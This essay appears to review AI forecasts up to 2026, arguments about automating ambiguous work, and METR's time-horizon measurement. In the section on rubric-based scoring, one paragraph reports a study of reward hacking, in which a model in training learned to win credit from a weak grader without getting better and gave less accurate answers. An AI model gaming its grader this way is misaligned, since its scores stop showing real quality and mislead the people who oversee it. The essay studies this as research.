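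Some of the scores are noisy. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro, matching the median LEAP expert's forecast for 2030, but that score came from a set of 15 hard problems. A reader of the institute's report pointed out that the model had solved five. Each extra problem solved would add almost seven percentage points. The experts' forecast was still too low, since Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

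### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project compared the speed of actual progress with the speed in the scenario for each numerical prediction in AI 2027. A score of 1 means that progress kept pace with the scenario, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. In early 2026 the project put the overall score at about 0.65. It averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Taking the predictions individually gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Todd's later figure of 70% to 90% suggests that progress had caught up somewhat by the autumn.

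Progress on SWE-bench Verified was among the slowest. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation by October 2025, while in the scenario a company reached it in June. The forecasters also judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than they had predicted, mainly because they now thought they had overestimated how much it was helping when they wrote the scenario. They found that AI helped a good deal with coding but less with other parts of the research.

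The time-horizon result depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress on the 80% horizon was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the forecast's model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published curve, which contained an error. A critic could fairly judge the forecast by the published curve. Even at two-thirds of the scenario's pace, AI progress could still be faster than nearly everyone else forecast.

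### Time horizons in 2026

Time horizons rose faster in 2026 than most panellists had expected. When LEAP opened its spring survey on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert had forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, so most of the expected increase came within three weeks of the survey opening. Todd's forecast of six hours appeared to be on track in October.

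Cotra made her forecast on 14 January, when the best model could complete about half of the tasks that take a person five hours. The trend since 2019 implied that this time horizon would reach a little under 20 hours by December. She forecast 24 hours because progress seemed to have accelerated, and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra then thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

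She abandoned the forecast before the results refuted it, since 12 hours is less than 24. The February estimate was also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The model solved 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. By July the best models were often completing tasks of 12 to 24 hours, which suggests that the 24-hour forecast for December was too low.

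### Revenue and use

Respondents to the AI Digest's survey expected the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be about half what it turned out to be. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic were at about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple, when it actually grew almost fivefold. Tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Even AI 2027's forecast for the following year was too low. It put the largest company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

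Use at work grew more modestly. AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, somewhat more than the 4% that most forecasters had expected. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts forecast that AI would assist with 18% of work hours in 2030. These figures count any help from AI, so they don't measure how much work AI could do alone. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

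### Mathematics

Forecasts about mathematics were the least accurate. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow, in 88 hours. On 6 October the company released results on 372 long-standing problems from a list of 4,000, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

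About 63% of these results are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Only 78 are counterexamples, which disprove a general statement with one case where it fails. The average result took about three hours of the computing that ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscribers use, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. The model produced nothing publishable on about nine in ten problems, but mathematicians had also failed to solve them.

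On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala used it as an example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

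In December, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI was not just disproving false conjectures.

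People who were following the field closely were surprised too. In early 2026 Scientific American described AI as nowhere near solving major open problems. The median LEAP expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that even after Navier–Stokes was solved, superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, was nearly right about the general pattern. He told Live Science, in *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, that within a few years AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures, including a few famous ones. But he also speculated in 2026 that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

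Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a large gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. The gap turned out to be small, so in mathematics, skill on a benchmark carried over to original research. That counts against the view that models can only repeat what they have practised. It is weaker evidence about ambiguous work, because an open conjecture still has an exact statement, and a computer can check a proof of it.

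### What company leaders predicted

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had also described them as working alone for days or weeks, as a capable employee would. In late 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true.

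Redwood first had to make the forecast precise enough to score. Anthropic wrote "we expect" in its blog post, but the document it submitted said only that such systems could emerge that soon. Redwood assumed a probability of about 50%. It took powerful AI to mean AI that can do virtually all AI research without human help, virtually all remote scientific work in most relevant fields, and the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. Redwood would count the forecast as wrong if AI clearly couldn't do these things by the start of July 2027.

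Redwood then worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027. By September 2026, agents would have to complete most of the engineering tasks that take people at an AI company many months. METR's trend implied a 50% horizon of only about 16 hours by the end of 2026. Redwood also expected the last steps to be slow, because tasks inside companies are messier than METR's and a few skills that are hard for AI could delay full automation.

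Agents in mid-2026 were far from being able to complete tasks that take many months, so Anthropic's forecast looks likely to fail, at least by Redwood's definition. But Redwood's own expectations were too low. It had projected an 80% horizon of three hours for the end of 2026, and agents reached that in the spring. It also expected AI companies' annualised revenue to reach about $100 billion by May 2027, but OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that by July 2026.

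In March 2025 Amodei also predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood believed this had not happened in time, though it thought the share of code written by AI was a poor measure. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster, though it was probably writing most of the code they committed.

Todd's rule of thumb is to allow up to three times as long as company leaders predict, which would put powerful AI between early 2027 and about the end of 2030. The rule is based on 18 months of mostly shorter-range predictions, so it may not hold for this one.

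### How wording changes the answer

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues put AI Impacts' questions about full automation to 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked some when unaided AI would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when it would be possible to build machines that could carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of reaching the task milestone by 2047 and the occupation milestone by 2116.

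These answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers put full automation of occupations 69 years later. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short and clear, while "occupation" makes them think of everything that goes on between the tasks. The survey can't confirm that explanation, but it does show that a date for "human-level AI" means little unless the reader knows what question was asked.

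AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines both sets of answers and gets a median of 2073. It also finds that the earlier, task-based date has received far more coverage, which makes researchers look more confident of early automation than they were as a group.

LEAP defines AGI differently, as a system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asks when most of its panellists will agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100 and, if it happens, a median date of 2050.

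LEAP has also misdescribed one of its results. It asked panellists to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that events most resembled a "rapid progress" scenario, and the average expert said 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first described this as the probability of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after readers objected, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The two are different because a forecaster who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose the scenario would also answer 23%, whatever probability they gave the scenario itself.

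### Few questions about ambiguous work

Nearly all of the benchmarks in these forecasts have answers that a computer can check. Epoch AI points out that even RE-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended machine-learning problems on which the AI Digest's respondents were almost exactly right, consists of clean tasks with quick feedback. Forecasters need questions with an agreed answer, so they choose tasks with clear tests of success. Scored forecasts will therefore tend to cover the tasks on which AI improves fastest.

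Cotra's predictions for 2026 include some of the few exceptions. In January she named two milestones in each of five areas, one that she gave an 80% chance of happening by the end of the year and a harder one that she gave 20%. She scored them in August, with help from two AI models, in a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence (2026). Overall, AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Several systems had got perfect scores at the Mathematical Olympiad, and one had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. She noted that she had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, which also made them easier for AI.

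The two logistics milestones were closer to ordinary ambiguous work. The easier one was organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, including the invitations, food, decorations and budget. One AI model's assessment was that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and the other's was that it had not happened. Cotra leaned towards the second view but called the result unclear, because AI seemed to her able to do every part of the job already, but she could find no example of it doing the whole job. The harder milestone was organising a wedding for 100 guests. AI was clearly far from that, which she attributed to weaknesses in reliability and judgement.

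Progress in logistics therefore roughly matched her forecast, while progress in mathematics that year was far ahead of it. Two milestones are too few to measure the gap, and the effort of setting up an agent may explain why nobody had tried using one for a birthday party. But they show that forecasters can score ambiguous work by asking about the outcome, such as whether the wedding took place. Most of the broader forecasts about whole jobs have not come due yet. Anthropic's will be one of the first, in 2027.

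## Why ambiguous work might be harder to automate, and the replies

Few scored forecasts cover ambiguous work, so the claim that AI will stay worse at it than at well-specified work rests partly on theory. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have offered several reasons to expect this, some older than language models. Research on human judgement gives a reason to expect the opposite, because people's judgements may be so inconsistent that a machine could match them without being very good.

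### Skills that nobody can write down

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He pointed out that even a thorough course in the theory of the motor car can't replace a driver's skill. The economist David Autor used this idea in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) to explain which work computers had taken over. To automate a task, a programmer had to write down its rules, but people can't state the rules they follow when they use judgement, flexibility or common sense. So computers took over routine work, and people kept doing the rest.

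The premise that programmers must state the rules is now out of date, because software can infer them. Autor noted that computer scientists were trying to get around the problem by building machines that learn from human examples. Engineers trained cars to drive this way, even though driving was Polanyi's own example, and language models learned to write without anyone listing the rules of good prose.

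A narrower version of the argument survives. Models need examples to learn from, and people often leave no record of how they made a judgement. When an editor cuts a paragraph, the published text doesn't record the other cuts she considered or why she rejected them. If a lack of examples holds AI back, models should be weakest at work that leaves few records, even when people find that work easy. Equal performance on well-recorded and poorly recorded work would count against this version.

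### Knowing which facts matter

Someone doing an ambiguous task also has to notice which facts are relevant. Early AI programs stored facts as statements in logic, and in 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty with this approach, which they called the frame problem. The programmer has to state what each action changes and also everything it leaves unchanged. Moving a cup doesn't repaint the wall, but the program can't infer this unless the programmer has included it. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts, that might take close to 100,000 statements about what stays the same.

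Logicians later found compact ways to write them. Philosophers were more interested in the broader problem of how a machine can pick out the few facts that matter without checking all the others. In 1984 Daniel Dennett illustrated it with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers then build a robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off soon after this robot proves that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls.

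The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked AI's methods in 1965, argued that no set of rules could determine what is relevant. A rule about relevance applies only in some situations, so the program needs another rule for when to apply it, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their bodies, needs and upbringing make some things stand out from the start. If computers have only facts and rules, they will fail wherever a programmer hasn't decided in advance what is relevant.

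Language models don't work by searching a list of facts. Training on text adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the words of a request tend to bring up whatever people mention in similar situations. Asked how to get a sofa through a narrow door, a model will probably suggest taking off the legs, and it won't spend any time on the colour of the walls. Models acquired much of this everyday context without having bodies, which is evidence against Dreyfus's explanation of how people do it. (He thought neural networks more promising than rules, but doubted that they would generalise as people do.)

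The problem hasn't disappeared, though. The chatbots that told a man to walk to the repair shop had been told he was taking his car there, but failed to use that fact. The problem is even harder when the request leaves out the relevant fact. An agent redesigning the checkout page would have to suspect that the odd security step had a reason, then find someone who knew it. Dreyfus's conclusion would look wrong if agents in unfamiliar workplaces discovered such facts about as often as new employees do.

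### Work without quick feedback

The argument that comes up most in current debates is about training, and Wiblin's account of the sceptical view relies on it. It has three premises:

1. Much of AI's recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, which needs a score for each attempt.
2. Ambiguous work offers few reliable scores, and they arrive slowly.
3. Skill gained on tasks with clear scores carries over only partly to other tasks.

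If all three are true, AI will improve more slowly at ambiguous work.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculates how little a model can learn from a score that arrives only at the end of a long task. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A model learning to predict text gets about 3 bits from each token (a word or part of a word) for most of its training. In reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail check, it may have to write 10,000 tokens to get a single bit, and Ord guesses that it writes about a million on tasks that take a person an hour or two. Reinforcement learning on these longer tasks therefore supplies something like a millionth as much information for the same amount of computing.

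A pass-or-fail result supplies at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. If the model already succeeds on 99% of attempts, the average attempt supplies about 0.08 bits, because the result is so predictable. This may be one reason reliability improves slowly.

Ord says his calculation may matter less than it appears to. Developers can award partial marks, which carry more information than a pass or fail. Also, much of the information in ordinary text is nearly worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty online comment, whereas knowing whether an attempt succeeded is always useful.

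Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning produces deep but narrow skill. A DeepMind agent was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses. Earlier language models often had abilities their developers hadn't known about, and Ord expects this to happen much less as reinforcement learning becomes the main training method. He would be wrong if new models kept getting better at things nobody had trained them to do.

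The calculation is about long tasks, whether or not they are ambiguous. It applies equally to a month-long programming project with a perfect test at the end. In practice, length and ambiguity are hard to separate, because longer tasks tend to have vaguer goals and to depend more on taste.

Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), also used OpenAI's published charts to estimate how much computing further gains would require. Raising a model's score on a mathematics exam from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much computing if the model used it to think about its answers, but about 10,000 times as much if the company used it for reinforcement learning. He expected another jump or two in reasoning ability before more reinforcement learning became too expensive.

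The shortage of information can't explain this result by itself. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient than learning from text, every score would take 10,000 times more computing to reach, but each further tenfold increase in computing would still bring the same gain. The gain shrinks only if efficiency keeps falling during training, as it may when the model's attempts get longer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* separately objects that the cost of any fixed level of ability falls fast. Progress on well-specified tasks in 2026 was faster than most forecasters expected, so Ord's limit has not yet shown up there.

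#### Scoring answers that no program can check

Developers can also replace the automatic check with scores from another model. Companies already collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a "reward model", which predicts those preferences and can score new answers during training. A newer method uses a rubric, a list of written criteria that another language model applies. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of many medical and scientific questions and label each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. However, the model wrote the criteria from reference answers, so someone already had to know what a good answer looked like, and in much ambiguous work nobody does.

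The gains in one test were modest. *Autorubric* (2026) reports training a small model on about 320 complicated requests, each with about seven criteria written by experts. On 81 other requests not used in training, the model's average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30. Even these gains may be overstated, because the researchers used the same 81 requests to choose which version of the model to keep.

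A model can also learn to score higher with a grader without improving. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, checked a grader's decisions against those of three stronger models. With a weak grader, the model in training increasingly earned credit that none of the three would have given. A better grader greatly reduced this but didn't end it. Even with the better grader, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges comparing overall quality preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise.

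Single graders also have known biases, such as favouring longer answers or whichever answer comes first, so *Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes combining several graders. That should help with errors in applying a rubric, but not when the rubric itself omits what matters, which is a typical problem with ambiguous tasks.

#### Does skill carry over?

Rubrics would matter less if training on checkable tasks also improved everything else. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubts that it does. He said on Patel's podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far skill carried over in a small model.

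They trained copies of the same model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy practised mathematics problems with an automatic check, and another practised open-ended chat requests, which a reward model scored. They then tested both on mathematics, programming and chat:

| Test | Before training | After checked mathematics | After scored chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
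| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended chat) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended chat) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Training a model on chat improved its mathematics and programming almost as much as training it on mathematics did, but training on mathematics produced only about 45% of chat training's gain on AlpacaEval 2 and about 70% on Arena-Hard. More training of the checkable kind didn't close the gap. A model that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many checkable questions scored only 30.3% on AlpacaEval 2.

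The third premise looks right in this case, since skill carried over only partly. But the result weakens the conclusion, because a reward model with no access to correct answers improved both kinds of work. We can't safely apply either finding to running a business, because the model was tiny by current standards and a chat request that takes one reply is much less ambiguous than most jobs. Some of the apparent gain in chat may also come from the model simply learning to behave like an assistant.

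A stronger test would be to train a large model only on checkable tasks and then give it long, ambiguous ones. If it improved equally fast at both, the argument from training would fail.

### Learning on the job

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, argues that the main obstacle is that models don't keep learning after training ends. In his view, employees are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and find small improvements as they practise. A language model forgets what it learned once a session is over, so it can't improve in this way, even if it starts out better than the average person at many of the tasks.

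He compares using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student has to leave after making a mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play from scratch. However good the notes were, no student would learn to play from them.

Patel had spent over a hundred hours building tools to help produce his podcast. He rated the models 5 out of 10 at simple language tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips. When he wrote an essay with a model, its suggestions were bad for the first four paragraphs, then became good once it had his rewrites to work from. By the next session, it had lost this information about his style. He estimated in June 2025 that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

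The obvious reply is that developers can give models better memory. An agent can keep notes between sessions and read a company's emails, documents and past decisions before it starts. METR's example of the software maintainer who guesses the cause of a bug from earlier ones looks less discouraging if an agent can read every earlier bug report in a few minutes.

Patel answers that written summaries lose too much. His coding agent sometimes undid an improvement they had worked out together because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. An agent that kept the full record would avoid that mistake. Records also seem to replace experience better in office work, much of which is already in writing, than in playing an instrument. They still can't contain what nobody wrote down, so this argument partly depends on Polanyi's.

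In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expected companies to release an early form of learning on the job in 2026, but thought that matching people at it might take another five to ten years. He also saw a contradiction in AI companies paying for practice environments to teach models web browsing and financial modelling in Excel. He argued that if models will soon learn such skills at work, this training is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close.

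A third possibility is that teaching models skills in advance is worthwhile even if it is very inefficient. A company has to teach a model Excel only once before it can run any number of copies, whereas every human employee has to learn it separately. This works less well for one boss's preferences, which are no use to other customers.

Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI will be able to do his small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. He gave the same odds that by 2032 AI will learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. For example, an AI video editor would understand his preferences after six months as well as a human editor would. Success well before those dates would be evidence against his view. A more direct test would be to keep the same model in the same job for six months and see whether it improves as much as a new employee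 does.

### Tasks that come in bundles

In 2025, the best models had a 50% success rate on software tasks that take people about an hour. Epoch AI asked why these models hadn't automated more of the work that takes people less than an hour. For example, people were still writing emails, most of which take only minutes.

One explanation was that time horizons depend heavily on the type of task. In chess, computers in the early 1990s would have had a horizon of hours or days. But on OSWorld's simple computer tasks, which typically took people under two minutes each, the best systems scored only a little over 40%, compared with about 73% for people. By the end of 2025, the best system had roughly caught up with people.

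The horizon also depended on the level of reliability required. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% cut it from an hour to about 15 minutes. The required odds of success rose fourfold, from 1:1 to 4:1, and the horizon became four times shorter. If the same pattern continued to 99% success, or odds of 99:1, the horizon would be about 36 seconds, but METR's researchers warned that they had too little data to estimate horizons at such high success rates.

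The third explanation is specific to ambiguous work. The tasks in a job share context, so it is hard to hand just one to a machine. Epoch AI's author went through some recent emails to see what an AI would have needed to answer them. Writing the replies was easy, but the AI would have needed context. To reply to a job enquiry, it would have had to know whether the author wanted the job, and to follow up on a project, it would have needed to know what two people had said in an earlier conversation. METR's time-horizon tasks mostly leave out such context, although its researchers tried to allow for this with a "messiness score", which counts the ways a task resembles real work.

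Bundling also shows why an AI with a long time horizon can't necessarily automate whole jobs. Any job consists of actions that each take about a second, but an AI that could do every one-second task still couldn't do a whole job alone, because somebody would have to divide up the work, pass on what each step needs and work out which step caused a failure.

There are two replies to this argument. Companies could reorganise work so that the tasks are easier to separate, as factories did for electric motors, but that may take decades. Or an AI could take over the whole bundle, including the conversations, without anyone having to separate the tasks. That could happen much faster, but only if the AI can also handle the ambiguous parts.

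If bundling is a serious obstacle, we would expect companies to automate long, self-contained tasks before short ones that depend on what colleagues said last week. If they automate both at the same rate without first reorganising the work, bundling is probably not what is holding them back.

### Human judgement may be a low bar

All these arguments compare AI with a person who handles ambiguity well, but to take over a decision, a machine only has to do about as well as the people now making it. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies comparing experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas, and the formulas generally did better. By 1965 he knew of only one study in which the experts had done better, and another psychologist disputed it.

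Very crude formulas can work too. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) gave equal weight to psychology students' test scores, their earlier grades and a rating of how selective their college had been. The total correlated at 0.48 with professors' later ratings of the students, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated at 0.19, though that figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students.

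Later reviews also found that formulas generally predict better than experts. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000) reports that this advantage held across types of judgement and levels of experience, and that experts did relatively worse when their information included interviews. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples of workers and students. Formulas predicted job performance with a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for experts, even though the experts knew the organisations and often had extra information. The gap was smaller for promotion (0.42 versus 0.36) and almost disappeared for academic outcomes other than grades (0.47 versus 0.46).

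Experts predict less accurately than formulas largely because they are inconsistent. A formula fitted to an expert's past judgements usually predicts better than the expert, because it gives each piece of information the same weight every time. Experts also disagree with each other, for instance when they judge research proposals, so an AI that sometimes disagrees with an expert isn't necessarily worse.

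However, these studies cover only part of judgement. Dawes argued that people are bad at combining information but good at knowing what to look for. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each and rated the overall severity. Their severity ratings didn't predict how long the patients would live, but a formula using the features they had recorded did.

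Dawes also predicted how happy couples were by subtracting how often they argued from how often they made love. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, notes that a formula based on rainfall in Nigeria would be just as simple but useless. The expertise lies in choosing what to measure. In the checkout example, a person has to trace the complaints to the postcode problem before any formula can help. Meehl's findings therefore give good reason to expect machines to match people at weighing known factors, but much less reason to expect it when the factors are unknown.

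Better predictions haven't been enough to replace human judgement either. Almost sixty years after Meehl's review, Kuncel and colleagues found that employers still relied mostly on human judgement to choose staff.

A fairer comparison for modern AI would give experts and models the same raw files and let each decide what to look for. If the experts consistently made better decisions, the low-bar argument would fail for ambiguous work. If the models did, they would have passed a much harder test than any of Meehl's formulas faced.

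## Timed tests with clear instructions

METR's time horizon is the best-known comparison of people and AI on the same work. METR gives both the same tasks, usually with the same instructions and tools, and measures how long a task can get before an AI agent starts to fail. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the tasks as self-contained and well-specified, with outcomes that a computer can score. Most are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The tasks leave out much of what makes work ambiguous, but some are messier than others, so they offer some evidence about how AI performs as tasks become less clear.

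### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by finding out how long each task takes a skilled person. The 2025 paper that introduced the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, took seconds. In another, which took 56 minutes, the person had to convert data from one format to another by working out the rules from examples. The longest took a day or more.

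The people METR timed had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended highly ranked universities. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, they succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. METR based its task times on successful attempts only, and used researchers' estimates for 21 tasks that nobody had timed.

If several people completed a task, METR took the geometric mean of their times. If one person took one hour and another took four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

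AI agents then attempted each task about eight times, and a computer marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a sliding scale, METR set the pass mark at roughly human performance.

The last step is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which p is 50%. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as going from four hours to eight. The fit uses the h and β that make the agent's actual successes and failures most likely. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h divided by 4^(1/β).

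Suppose two agents attempt three tasks eight times each:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on a 15-minute task | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Successes on a 1-hour task | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Successes on a 4-hour task | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Fitted β | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| 50% time horizon | 1 hour | 2.5 hours |
| 80% time horizon | 10 minutes | 4 minutes |

Agent B does at least as well on every task, but its 80% horizon is shorter. Its extra successes on the 4-hour task flatten the whole curve, which then predicts more failures on short tasks. One of the original paper's main authors acknowledges this problem in a note METR published about nine months later. This problem may help explain an odd result for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model set a record with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes,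 but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models.

A time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for how long an agent can keep working. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people.

### How fast time horizons have grown

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes. According to the 2025 paper, the horizon of the best models had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

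METR (2026) revised the tasks in January, adding 73, removing 15 and updating 53. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The revision made recent growth look faster:

| Task set | Doubling time since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 tasks | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
| Revised, 228 tasks | 197 days | 131 days | 89 days |

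The estimated doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, after METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold if it doubles every seven months.

Some of this acceleration could come from the change in tasks. In the January revision, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend steeper even though the models hadn't changed. But growth had also sped up on the original tasks, where the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period and 109 days since 2024.

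Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, gives another reason for caution about the acceleration. He refitted the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up in that period may have come from how little difficulty increases over that range. The rise since then, to about 12 hours in February 2026, was through the range where difficulty increases more.

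#### The trend is firmer than any one estimate

The error bars on individual models are wide. On the revised tasks, Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. Before the revision, the upper end was above 20 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 was even wider, and Lee reports that David Rein of METR publicly stressed how noisy the measurement was. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

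The doubling time is less sensitive to these errors. If METR chose tasks that were unusually easy for AI, all the models' horizons would be too long by a similar factor, but the rate of growth would be about right. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by reanalysing METR's data with different assumptions about the human times. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as two people's times typically differ, the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

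Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a failure after six hours suggests the task takes longer than six hours. METR had left the failures out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Leaving them out probably makes AI look slightly worse than it is.

The long tasks are the weakest part of the data. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting at least eight hours and used estimates for the other 26. If those estimates are systematically too high or too low, the measured recent acceleration could be wrong. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks. If it had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

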